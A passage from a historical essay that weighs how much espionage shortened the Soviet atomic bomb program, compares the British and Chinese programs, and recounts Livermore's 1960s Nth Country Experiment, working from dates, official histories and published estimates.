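| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | 1951 | An industrial country working independently |
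| Langmuir | 1946 | 1949 | Excellent Soviet scientists |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | No explicit allowance for spying |

Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to forecast a later date for the Soviet bomb and to be further wrong. Groves knew, unlike most commentators, that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He was also an engineer who had seen how hard the plants were to build. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles, since the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet industry did slow the program more than anything else. But Groves misjudged Stalin, who could put the bomb ahead of his people's basic needs and take factories from half of Europe.

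The CIA's probable date for the first Soviet bomb was nearly four years too late. Espionage explains at most part of that error, because American analysts were also wrong about Soviet uranium ore and about how much Stalin was willing to spend.

### Estimates after the test

The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reports that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain from Fuchs alone at between one and two years. Dean gave this estimate in November 1950, nine months after Fuchs's arrest. He reasoned that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs had been in a position to know everything they did.

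The following April the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It argued that they had helped with materials as well as the weapon. The Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant, but thanks to Fuchs the Soviets could go straight to gaseous diffusion, the best of them. The committee also thought the American program would have been at least 18 months further along if the Americans had known early in the war what Moscow knew by the end of 1945.

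Groves had considered a similar question in 1945, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked how long he would need to build a bomb again if he had his experience and knowledge but no plants. Groves thought it would take about two years, compared with almost three the first time, a saving of less than one year rather than the committee's 18 months. The committee may have been counting from an earlier date, when American officials were still deciding whether to build a bomb.

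Groves also denied that choosing the best enrichment process at the start would have saved time. He said that using only one process would stretch the two years to three or even four. He would not explain why in public, but the reason was probably that the wartime plants at Oak Ridge worked in series, each enriching the product of another.

The committee measured more than the date of the first test because it was worried about how soon the Soviet Union could mount an atomic attack, which depended on how many bombs it had. Fuchs's reports on diffusion were important for making more bombs, but they did not help with the August 1949 test, because that bomb used plutonium. The committee also counted reactor secrets that it only suspected Pontecorvo of betraying.

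The best-known estimate is in Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which says that, according to the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That is a saving of between 16 months and a little over three years. Holloway bases this on the strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering, not on a calculation, and adds that the intelligence would have been worth more if Soviet leaders had paid attention to it during the war. The same year, the Federation of American Scientists credited the spies with saving about two years, "according to some estimates." The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sources repeat other people's estimates.

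Russian estimates came out of a dispute over who deserved credit for the bomb. After the Soviet Union collapsed, two intelligence veterans, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, claimed that it was mainly the work of spies. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this claim in *The Khariton version* in 1993. But in a 1994 article quoted by Shamberg, they called the role of intelligence outstanding and said it had helped to lay the foundations of the Soviet atomic industry and guarantee the first explosion. That May, Russia's foreign intelligence service called its own contribution "subsidiary", even though it had reason to claim more.

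According to several Russian publications that Shamberg cites, using the American design saved Soviet scientists a year of work. Brisch, a physicist who worked on the first bomb, says Fuchs's information saved them a year at most. He adds that Fuchs later claimed only to have helped them avoid dead ends. The bomb's designers naturally preferred a low figure, while American officials had some reason to prefer a high one, because blaming a traitor was less embarrassing than admitting that their forecasts had been wrong.

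In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin gives the lowest estimate. He thinks it is an open question whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything they received. But he has no doubt that the spies greatly reduced the scientists' uncertainty.

| Estimate | Time saved | What the estimate covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dean, 1950 | 1–2 years | Fuchs only, chiefly his knowledge of the bomb |
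| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | Bomb design, enrichment and reactors |
| Holloway, 1994 | About 1½–3 years | Intelligence on the American bomb generally |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | About 2 years | The spies taken together |
| Shamberg | 1 year of work | The American design only |
| Brisch | 1 year at most | Fuchs's information on the tested bomb |
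| Gordin | Perhaps none | All the intelligence, less the time spent checking it |

Some of these figures are compatible. The American design could have saved a year of work, and intelligence as a whole, including help with reactors, could have brought the test forward by more than that.

### The slack in the design

KB-11, the Soviet weapons laboratory, had solved its design problems by January 1949 and tested the bomb's components until August, when the plutonium parts were ready.

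If the design was really finished in January, it was ready about seven months before the plutonium, and KB-11 could have finished up to seven months later without delaying the test. If the component tests were essential and could not have ended sooner, the design and the plutonium were ready at almost the same time, and KB-11 had hardly any time to spare.

An estimate based on the government's timetable falls in between. In February 1948 the government ordered KB-11 to present the plutonium bomb by 1 March 1949. By that date the design problems were solved, but the metal works had not made its first piece of plutonium, and the parts would not be ready for another five months. Five months is a reasonable middle figure for the slack. It may be a little low, because the designers had no reason to finish testing early if they knew the plutonium was late.

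The American schedule had no slack in 1945. Groves told the senators that he had ordered Los Alamos to be ready to test as soon as it had enough material and could process it, and that the laboratory was, as he remembered it, three days late. A few more months of design work would have delayed the American test by as long. Extra design work would have delayed the Soviet test only if it had taken more than a few months.

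The time that information took off the Soviet test date can then be written as:

time saved = the larger of (months of design work saved − slack) and (months by which the plutonium came sooner)

Suppose first that the spies did nothing to speed up the plutonium. The table shows how much earlier the test came.

| Design work saved | With 7 months' slack | With 5 months' slack | With no slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
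| 12 months | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 11 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 17 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| 36 months | 29 months | 31 months | 36 months |

If the American design saved Soviet scientists a year of work, as Shamberg's sources say, it probably brought the test forward by only about seven months, because the schedule had five months' slack. To bring the test forward by a full year, the design would have had to save 17 months of work.

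Adding the time espionage saved on the weapon to the time it saved on the materials overstates how much earlier the test came. Suppose the stolen design saved 18 months of work, the design was finished five months before the plutonium was ready, and stolen reactor data brought the plutonium forward by nine months. Espionage then brought the test forward by 13 months, not 22, because without it the two delays would have overlapped.

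It is hard to say how much sooner the Soviet Union produced plutonium because of espionage. Its first reactor had to wait for uranium regardless, and the Smyth Report had already disclosed in August 1945 that the Americans made plutonium in graphite reactors with natural uranium. The spies' drawings and measurements must have helped the reactor builders avoid some mistakes, but they seem more likely to have saved several months than years.

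Gordin's suggestion that the spies saved no time is right only if KB-11 could have invented an implosion bomb in at most seven months more than it took to check and copy one. That seems unlikely, since the Americans had needed thousands of people and a complete change of direction in mid-1944 to do so. The months KB-11 spent checking the American design also caused little delay, because the bomb could not have been tested any earlier without plutonium.

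His argument about uncertainty is stronger. KB-11 had assembled a reserve set of explosives at the test site, but the metal works had made plutonium parts for only one bomb. If the first test had failed, the designers would have had to find out why and then wait for more plutonium. Using a design that had already worked in New Mexico made such a failure much less likely. An estimate in months of work leaves out this benefit, which is valuable even if the most likely test date stays the same.

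### Thirty-one months and thirty-two

Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the Americans tested a bomb 31 months later. Kurchatov's first reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later.

The match is remarkable because Kurchatov knew much more in December 1946 than Fermi had known four years earlier. He knew that large reactors made plutonium in quantity, that a plutonium gun did not work and that implosion did. Yet the Soviet Union was no faster. In both countries, crews still had to build a production reactor, run it for months and process the plutonium. Knowing that another country has done this makes the work less risky, but it does not make uranium turn into plutonium any faster. Gordin notes that no country since has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took, although they all knew that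 it could be done.

This suggests that industrial capacity limited how fast the program could go, whatever information it had. The information could still have saved time. The Soviet Union had lost much of its industry in the war and was short of many kinds of equipment, so without stolen designs it might well have taken much longer than 32 months. In that case, the information made up for weaker industry, and the two intervals were equal by coincidence.

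The Soviet program gained time on the American one in the first half of the interval, where information could help the most, but lost it in the second, where output mattered more. The first Hanford reactor started almost 22 months after Fermi's. The Soviet production reactor reached full power only 18 months after Kurchatov's first reactor, partly because its designers, reassured by the American example, had begun work before Kurchatov's ran. From there the Americans needed less than ten months to reach a test, while the Soviets needed 14. The Soviets had only one production reactor, which broke down, while the Americans had three running at Hanford by February 1945.

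The result also depends on the starting date. The American test came 35 months after the official start of the Manhattan Project, while the Soviet test came 48 months after Stalin's decree of August 1945. Most of the extra time passed before Kurchatov had enough uranium for his first reactor, so a comparison that begins with each country's first chain reaction leaves out the worst Soviet shortage. It also leaves out any help from intelligence before the Soviet chain reaction in December 1946, such as showing Kurchatov which kind of reactor to build.

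### A Soviet bomb without the American design

The dates also allow a rough estimate of the delay if Fuchs and Hall had sent nothing about implosion. Soviet designers would probably have planned a plutonium gun, the only method described in the Smyth Report. Los Alamos gave up the gun when it found that reactor-made plutonium was unsuitable for it, and tested an implosion bomb about a year later. The Soviet metal works received its first plutonium from the separation plant at the end of February 1949. If KB-11 had made the same discovery that spring and then worked as fast as Los Alamos, it would have tested a bomb in the spring of 1950, about eight months later than it actually did.

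KB-11 would probably not have worked that fast. Even with a description of the American bomb, it needed about 21 months from the opening of its laboratories in the spring of 1947 to solve the design problems. Another 21 months from the spring of 1949 would have taken it to the beginning of 1951, nearly a year and a half after the actual test.

Soviet physicists might have done better than this. Two of them had discovered spontaneous fission, so they could have suspected the problem with plutonium before they had much of it. Someone at KB-11 could also have thought of implosion independently. But copying the design took 21 months, and inventing one should take longer.

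Some people treat the bomb that KB-11 designed itself as evidence that the Soviet program hardly needed its spies. Lev Altshuler, Evgeny Zababakhin, Yakov Zeldovich and Konstantin Krupnikov argued for the design in a 1949 report, and the Soviet Union tested it on 24 September 1951, with a yield equivalent to 38,000 tons of TNT. According to Khariton and Smirnov, the decision to copy the American bomb forced the designers to slow down, so their own bomb would presumably have been ready sooner without the copy.

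The 1951 bomb probably could not have been ready by August 1949. Experiments on it began only in the spring of 1948, and a year later the designers had calculations and laboratory results but not a finished weapon. The bomb also came from a program that had spies. Its designers had been working on implosion under Khariton, who had read the American description. The bomb shows that they were very good at improving an implosion design once they had one, but it is little help in estimating how long they would have needed to think of implosion and trust it.

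Even if nobody at KB-11 had thought of implosion, the Soviet Union could eventually have built a bomb from enriched uranium, which works with the simpler gun method. But a gun-type bomb needs much more uranium than an implosion bomb, and the first diffusion plant was making only tens of kilograms a year by the end of 1952. A gun-type bomb would therefore probably not have been ready before 1952 or 1953, and it might have taken longer without Fuchs's reports on diffusion.

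Groves told Vandenberg that knowledge and experience would cut the work from almost three years to two, which gives one more check. If knowledge also saved the Soviet Union about a year, its first test would otherwise have come in mid-1950. If knowledge saved the same proportion, a third, the four years from Stalin's decree to the test would have been six, and the test would have come in August 1951. Both savings may be somewhat high for the spies alone, because Groves was imagining a team that had already built a bomb, whereas KB-11 had only papers. The Soviets would also have had the Smyth Report even without spies.

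A saving of one to two years fits these dates best, and most of it came from the design rather than from help with the plutonium. Brisch's estimate of "a year at the most" is possible if KB-11 would have found implosion quickly on its own. The first Soviet test would have slipped to late 1952, the end of Holloway's range, only if KB-11 had struggled with implosion for more than three years after its first plutonium arrived, or if the plutonium had arrived much later.

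## Britain, which had the knowledge, and China, which was given equipment

Soviet designers had to rebuild the American bomb from other people's papers, whereas several British scientists had helped design it at Los Alamos. They brought home the design and some of the tacit knowledge that spies could not pass on. Yet Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, 37 months after the Soviet Union. China had very few nuclear scientists when it began in 1955. The Soviet Union trained Chinese engineers and sold China machinery, then withdrew with most of the work unfinished. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

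### What the British brought home

In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British bomb project, told Winston Churchill that the work had become too large and costly for Britain. According to a chronology from the British Academy, he advised moving the design work and its staff to the United States. Churchill and Roosevelt merged the British and American projects in August 1943. British teams then worked on gaseous diffusion in New York, on magnetic enrichment at Berkeley and, with the Canadians, on reactors in Montreal. The British group at Los Alamos included Frisch, Peierls, Fuchs and William Penney, a mathematician who watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

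The British knew the implosion bomb well, but they had never designed a production reactor and knew little about the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium. They had also taken no part in the American work on the bomb's neutron source.

In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited Americans from sharing nuclear information even with close allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. The arrest of Nunn May that February had helped the bill pass, but the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022) points to another motive. The Americans knew that Britain, with its Los Alamos veterans, was the next country most likely to build a bomb, and they saw no advantage in helping it.

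Penney's designers therefore relied heavily on what the veterans remembered. They decided to follow the American plutonium bomb as closely as they could, for much the same reasons as Khariton. Like KB-11, they still had to develop working explosive charges, detonators and firing circuits. Fuchs, who was still spying, did some of the calculations.

### From the decision to the test

Ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium on 18 December 1945, more than a year before they formally decided to make bombs. Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, took charge of the program, and the engineer Christopher Hinton was responsible for building the plants. In May 1946 Groves advised Portal against building any reactor. The Hanford reactors had nearly shut down because neutrons were distorting their graphite.

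That October, ministers also considered a diffusion plant. They were about to reject it as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late and told them that Britain had to have this thing whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it."

A small committee of ministers, which met only once, formally decided to build the bomb on 8 January 1947. The ministers responsible for spending were absent, according to the UK government account. *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history by Gowing and Arnold, who had free access to government documents, describes the decision as almost instinctive, arising from a belief that a great power must have every major new weapon. Penney learned only in May that he would lead the design.

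Hinton's engineers first planned a water-cooled reactor like those at Hanford. Such a reactor could overheat disastrously if its water supply failed, so the Americans had put theirs in a remote area. The only comparable places in Britain were in the north and west of Scotland. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use gas cooling instead, and they settled on air because the United States would not supply helium for weapons work. Even a full set of Hanford drawings would therefore have been of limited use.

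Construction began in September 1947 at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland. The next year the American reactor designer Walter Zinn visited under a new agreement that allowed some exchange of information. He told the British more about how neutrons affected graphite, and they had to change the layout of blocks that were already being machined. If they had learned this two or three years later, they would have had to deal with it in a finished reactor.

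The two reactors started in October 1950 and June 1951. Both made less plutonium than planned because the designers had miscalculated. The chemical plant that extracted the plutonium used a process that the Montreal team had invented and tried on a single fuel rod from Hanford. The plant received its first radioactive fuel in February 1952 and produced plutonium metal at the end of March, but the metal was too impure for a bomb.

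The frigate HMS *Plym* took the bomb on board without its plutonium core on 5 June 1952 and later sailed for Australia. Penney received his first shipment of plutonium from Windscale that June. His team had enough by the August deadline only because Windscale took extraordinary measures and the designers had found a way to use less. The core followed by air, and the bomb exploded inside *Plym* off the Monte Bello Islands on 3 October.

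### Why Britain tested after the Soviet Union

The dates show where Britain fell behind:

| Step | Soviet Union | Britain | British lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reactor | December 1946 | August 1947 | 8 months |
| First production reactor | June 1948 | October 1950 | 28 months |
| Plutonium separation begins | End of 1948 | February 1952 | 38 months |
| First test | August 1949 | October 1952 | 37 months |

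The whole gap between Britain and the Soviet Union had opened by the time Britain began to separate plutonium. From the start of its own plutonium separation, Britain took about seven months to reach a test, and the Soviet Union took about eight.

Penney's team did not have a finished bomb waiting for plutonium. The first explosive charges were delivered in 1952, and the special plant for the neutron source opened only that June. The designers planned their work around the plutonium timetable and used nearly all the time it allowed. With more people they could presumably have finished sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the plutonium before testing.

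Britain did not lack uranium. By the end of 1946 it had received about 1,350 tons of ore, mainly from the rich mine in the Belgian Congo, while Kurchatov depended on captured German oxide. Britain had to cancel a planned reactor in 1949 to save uranium, but the two at Windscale went ahead.

Britain's later start explains part of its delay. Stalin issued his decree less than four months before the British approved a reactor, but he immediately gave the project free use of Soviet industry. Soviet engineers began designing their production reactor in March 1946. A year later, the British were still changing the basic type of theirs.

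Britain was also short of money. Gowing and Arnold put spending between 1946 and 1953 at £72 million for Hinton's production organization, almost £27 million for the research center at Harwell and more than £9.5 million for the weapons establishment. At the exchange rates of the time, the total was roughly a fifth of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. Weapon design accounted for about 9 percent of British spending, compared with 4 percent in the American project.

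The government knew it could hardly afford this. The war had destroyed about 250,000 homes, and in early 1947 factories stopped work for lack of coal. Hinton accepted a salary far below what his old chemical company offered him. Penney first thought he needed 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500, and the ministry had to take people from other projects, some of which it cancelled. The missile program fought to keep electronics experts whom Penney needed. When Penney asked for a site of his own, the Royal Air Force refused to give up the first airfield that officials chose.

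A Soviet manager in Penney's position would have had Beria to settle such disputes. British ministers had called the plutonium plant at Windscale a matter of "the highest urgency and importance," but they were also trying to rebuild housing and exports, and they did not conscript workers for it. They may have felt they had time, since British officials did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1954.

First-hand knowledge seems to have saved Britain staff and money more than time. Penney reproduced the implosion bomb with a fraction of the staff Los Alamos had needed to invent it. Without its Los Alamos veterans, Britain would have had to find many more scientists or wait longer for a bomb.

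### What the Soviet Union gave China

Mao Zedong asked for help with nuclear weapons when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in October 1954. Khrushchev was surprised. He told Mao that China could rely on Soviet protection and should spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor. On 15 January 1955, after geologists had found promising uranium deposits, Mao and other party leaders approved a weapons program anyway.

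China's leaders had little idea of what it involved. Premier Zhou Enlai told the State Council that month that the leaders recognized only some of the terms in the documents when physicists briefed them. He asked the minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy. When the minister said no, Zhou told him to sit in on some classes.

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to argue that the Soviet Union became more generous with nuclear aid because Khrushchev was giving it in exchange for Mao's political support. He offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy while competing for power after Stalin's death, and help with weapons in 1957, soon after Mao had backed him against rivals who tried to remove him. The timing is consistent with this argument, although the decision to help with weapons also followed years of Chinese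 requests.

The main agreements were:

| Date | What the Soviet Union agreed to | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1955 | Joint uranium prospecting, with Soviet equipment | China ran its own mines from 1956, with Soviet experts still there |
| April 1955 | A research reactor, a cyclotron and training | Both machines were complete in 1958 |
| August 1956 | Help in building nuclear plants and laboratories | Many were unfinished in 1960 |
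| October 1957 | Equipment for enriching uranium, uranium gas to start the plant, a sample bomb with blueprints, and help with a test site | Crews were still installing enrichment equipment in 1960, and the sample bomb never came |
| September 1958 | A detailed list of projects, due in 1959 or 1960 | 9 of 30 were complete by September 1960 |

Training may have been as valuable as machinery. Chinese physicists worked at an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of that institute's costs. A Soviet team under Evgeny Vorobyev taught at the Institute of Physics in Beijing. The Beijing institute's former head recalled that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived in 1957 and 6,000 when he left in late 1959, though the second figure probably includes all the staff. A Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear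 ministry, but the figure in Russian sources is 640.

China also received some design information, although people usually remember the sample bomb. The Nuclear Museum records that a Soviet delegation under E. A. Negin came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how a nuclear weapon is made. According to Shen and Xia, Moscow allowed each specialist to lecture only on his own part of a 1951 bomb and refused to share anything newer. The 1951 bomb was probably one of KB-11's own designs, in which case the Chinese heard about a better bomb than the one the Soviet Union had copied from the Americans.

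The Chinese scholars Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, whom Shen and Xia quote, conclude that the Soviet Union shared advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the gaseous diffusion enrichment plant or its barriers. *China's Nuclear Programme* says that Soviet engineers supervised the reactor's construction and got the equipment working but never handed over the initial designs they had promised.

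### The withdrawal

Relations worsened in August 1958, when China shelled an island held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan without telling Moscow first. Then the Chinese recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile and refused for months to let Soviet experts examine it. When they handed it over, a crucial part of its guidance system was missing.

Soviet officials had been stalling over the sample bomb. They first asked for a special storeroom, then said the finished storeroom was not secure enough. According to a Russian account, the bomb and its documents sat in sealed railcars under guard for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them.

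Khrushchev decided against the transfer. The Soviet Central Committee's *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (20 June 1959) explained that it could wreck talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. In the full translation that Shen and Xia print, the letter also argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, because Soviet experts thought it would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and would not need the data on the bomb until then.

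The argument was convenient for a government that was breaking a promise, but it was sound. China had to wait four and a half years for its material.

The loss of the engineers was more serious. In July 1960 the five specialists in charge of installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant went home. By 23 August every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had left. They took important blueprints with them, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. Of the 30 industrial projects, 14 still had no complete mechanical design. Nine had to shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

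### What Chinese engineers finished alone

China code-named its first bomb 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. The nuclear ministry aimed to achieve a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have bombs in stock in eight. Zhou told it to cut back some programs and concentrate on the most urgent. A reactor for making plutonium fell behind, and the first bomb used uranium from Lanzhou.

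Chinese engineers had to complete the installation at Lanzhou and learn to run it. They also had to make their own diffusion barriers and the uranium gas that the Soviet Union had agreed to provide. Because the Soviet designers had done the key work, the Chinese often had to start a project over.

All this happened during and just after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The party protected the program by diverting people and facilities to it from elsewhere. It had already assigned about 10,000 graduates, technicians, officials and workers to atomic energy in 1956. In July 1961 it ordered other departments to give up senior scientists, factory directors, technical schools, instrument factories and an experienced team of shaft miners. It also transferred a sanatorium and classed all the ministry's freight as military transport.

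Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. On 21 September Zhou wrote to Mao that China could test the bomb that autumn or the following spring, or wait longer for strategic reasons. The leaders chose the autumn, and the bomb exploded on 16 October.

These dates limit how much the missing sample bomb could have delayed China's test. Even if the railcars had arrived in 1959, China would have had no uranium to put in a bomb before January 1964. The sample could have brought the test forward by nine months at most, and probably by much less, because the Chinese still had to turn the uranium into metal parts and assemble the bomb. It might also have freed some designers to help with the plants.

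The Soviet withdrawal from the plants probably delayed China more than the lack of a sample bomb did. In 1959 Soviet experts had expected fissile material in mid-1961 at the earliest, two and a half years before Lanzhou delivered it. The withdrawal did not cause all of that delay, since the experts had given only an earliest date and the famine would have slowed the work anyway. But the delay was several times longer than the time the sample bomb could have saved.

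Estimates of the overall value of Soviet aid differ much more. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this and says that China did not depend on Soviet aid, citing Liu and Liu's finding that China was still on course to test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. Many Chinese histories also stress self-reliance, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) describes the program after the break as self-reliant.

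When the Soviets left, China already had a research reactor, thousands of trained staff, plant designs and much of the equipment for Lanzhou, so its being on course afterward is little evidence of how it got there. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, which seems right. Fifteen years is too high an estimate of the time saved, because China then finished an enrichment plant by itself in under four. Several years is more plausible, though nobody knows how China would have enriched uranium if it had been unable to buy the machines.

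### Comparing the two

Britain lacked plants, while China at first lacked plants and people who could run them.

| | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to build a bomb | January 1947 | January 1955 |
| Construction of the first plant for bomb material begins | September 1947 | 1958 |
| First plutonium metal or weapons-grade uranium | March 1952 | January 1964 |
| First test | October 1952 | October 1964 |
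| Time from decision to test | 69 months | 117 months |

Both countries spent most of the time between the start of construction and their first test getting their plants to produce fissile material. Britain took four and a half years from breaking ground to produce its first plutonium, and China took between five and six years to produce its first weapons-grade uranium. Britain tested a bomb six months after that, and China nine months after.

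China took much longer than Britain to begin construction. It spent at least three years looking for uranium, training engineers and persuading Khrushchev to sell it the equipment, while Britain broke ground eight months after its decision, or 21 months after approving a reactor in December 1945. So the knowledge that Britain had and China lacked made a difference, but much of it was ordinary competence in physics, chemistry and engineering rather than secrets.

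Comparing the totals of 69 and 117 months cannot settle whether knowledge or equipment is worth more, because the countries differed in too many other ways. Britain was far richer and had chemical and engineering firms that China could not match. China gave its program a higher priority, and its leaders could move people and factories by decree. China also chose diffusion, the route that had given Soviet industry the most trouble, and lost its supplier halfway through.

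Comparing Britain with the Soviet Union is more useful, since both were industrial countries recovering from the war and both copied the same plutonium bomb. Britain had better information and easier access to uranium, but it was three years slower because the Soviet government was willing to put far more money and labor into its plants.

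## The Nth Country Experiment: designing a bomb from public sources

Khariton's designers worked from stolen papers and Penney's from memories of Los Alamos, so neither program shows how long good physicists would need to design a bomb without secret information. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, the second of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to try it using only public sources.

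The experiment's name came from intelligence analysts, who worried in the 1950s about which "fourth country" would get the bomb and began to write about an "Nth country" when France tested one in 1960. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published many of the project's papers, notes that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

### Three physicists and their rules

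*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) states that the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. The explosion had to be "militarily significant," a term nobody defined further.

David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden had all received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solids and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one, from a Los Alamos veteran, but could not remember hearing of implosion before he came to Livermore.

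Selden, then a young Army officer, recalled in the 1967 report that he had tried to tell his interviewer, Glenn Werth, all the nuclear physics he knew, and had found it strange that Werth did not mind how little that was. In a newspaper interview, *How two students built an A-bomb* (Burkeman, 2003), he instead remembered a discouraging evening of questions from Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist. He may have met both men. The article also describes the project as a covert Pentagon operation, although Livermore ran it for itself.

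The physicists could read anything unclassified, but not the laboratory's classified information. They still needed security clearances, because American law made their notes secret as soon as they wrote them. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They also kept a list of possible leaks. One was a curious paperweight on a colleague's desk, which they avoided asking about in case they learned something classified.

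When the physicists wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they described it on paper and passed it to the committee. Livermore staff, acting as the Nth country's support groups, worked out the result using only methods from the open literature. The physicists received the answer days later, without knowing whether it came from a real test or a calculation.

The committee never volunteered information. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares it to a New Englander who, when asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the driver is headed the wrong way. In the first year and a half, the physicists postponed some requests and dropped others because they did not want to look foolish in front of senior weapons designers.

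The physicists in the experiment chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb. They wrote that they could have finished a uranium gun-type bomb much sooner, but that implosion seemed to have more of a future and was a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed the design for the laboratory, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

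The laboratory had planned for the experiment to last a year. It took almost three:

| Date | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| May 1964 | Dobson and Pipkorn begin, part time |
| March 1965 | Selden joins, full time |
| December 1965 | First complete design |
| April 1966 | The design that they later submit as final |
| December 1966 | Full report |
| April 1967 | Imaginary test |

In late 1965 the physicists thought they could submit a final design in "a month or two." Their calculations then gave them a much better understanding of the problem, and they needed most of another year. They admitted they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long the extra work would take.

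The work took only about three person-years because most of it was part time. Dobson and colleagues say almost half of that time went into the final report and other documentation.

### Did the design work?

On 10 April 1967 the committee gave the physicists a party, with a small cake that read "Welcome to the Club." Dobson and Selden then briefed officials in Washington and at the other weapons laboratories in the style of a television news program. Selden recalled that some of their listeners had hoped designing a bomb would be very difficult, while others thought a high school student could do it in a garage.

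Dobson told Burkeman that the team learned how they had done only after their last briefing, when James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who had coordinated the answers to their questions, took them aside. Frank said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson's timing cannot be quite right, because the 1969 report says the laboratory gave them test results in April 1967. Perhaps those results covered only what instruments at a test would have recorded, and Frank was the first to tell them plainly what the results meant.

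Government censors removed the predicted and calculated yields from both reports, so outsiders must judge the design from fragments. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that the most informative fragments are unfavorable. Eby and Germain wrote that Livermore's computer calculations differed from two of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein found no sign in the summary report that anyone but the three physicists expected the bomb to work as planned, and guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

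The later documents make it less likely that the experiment failed. Frank told audiences in 1968 that it had used only public sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. A State Department notice for one of the briefings also called the design workable. Eby and Germain's criticism is compatible with this, since the physicists could have predicted the yield badly and still designed a bomb that would destroy a city. But the laboratory never built the bomb, so its verdict rests on calculations.

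### What the experiment left out

Frank wrote that making the fissile material and designing the weapon are the two major technical problems for a country that wants a few bombs. The experiment dealt only with design. Under its rules, the physicists also had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which excluded manufacturing and procurement from the exercise.

An appendix to the summary report estimates that some of the missing facilities, a reactor and the plants to process uranium and plutonium, would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred employees. The design had taken three person-years of work. Selden later said that obtaining the material "drives the whole project."

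The physicists had help that many countries would lack. Staff at one of the best weapons laboratories in the world acted as their imaginary support groups, so their experiments were always properly done, even if the answers were terse. A real Nth country would have had to train people to do the experiments and learn which results to trust. The three were also not ordinary physicists. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed them in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

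Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a bomb. Dobson and Selden themselves thought the task was harder than some people in their audiences believed and easier than others did. Selden said that people often overstate how easy it is, since there are "thousands of ways to do it wrong."

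In other ways the rules made the work harder than it would have been in a real program. The physicists worked part time and, for the first year and a half, mostly alone, so they sometimes did the same work twice. They could not argue with experienced colleagues, which Frank considered a serious loss. They also had to finish the design before any of it was built, whereas real designers revise the plans as they learn from the first parts they build.

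### What designers know and cannot write down

Frank told his audiences that many people after the war had believed in a secret that one country could pass to another on a few sheets of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding was much harder to transfer. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi developed a similar idea into an argument about disarmament.

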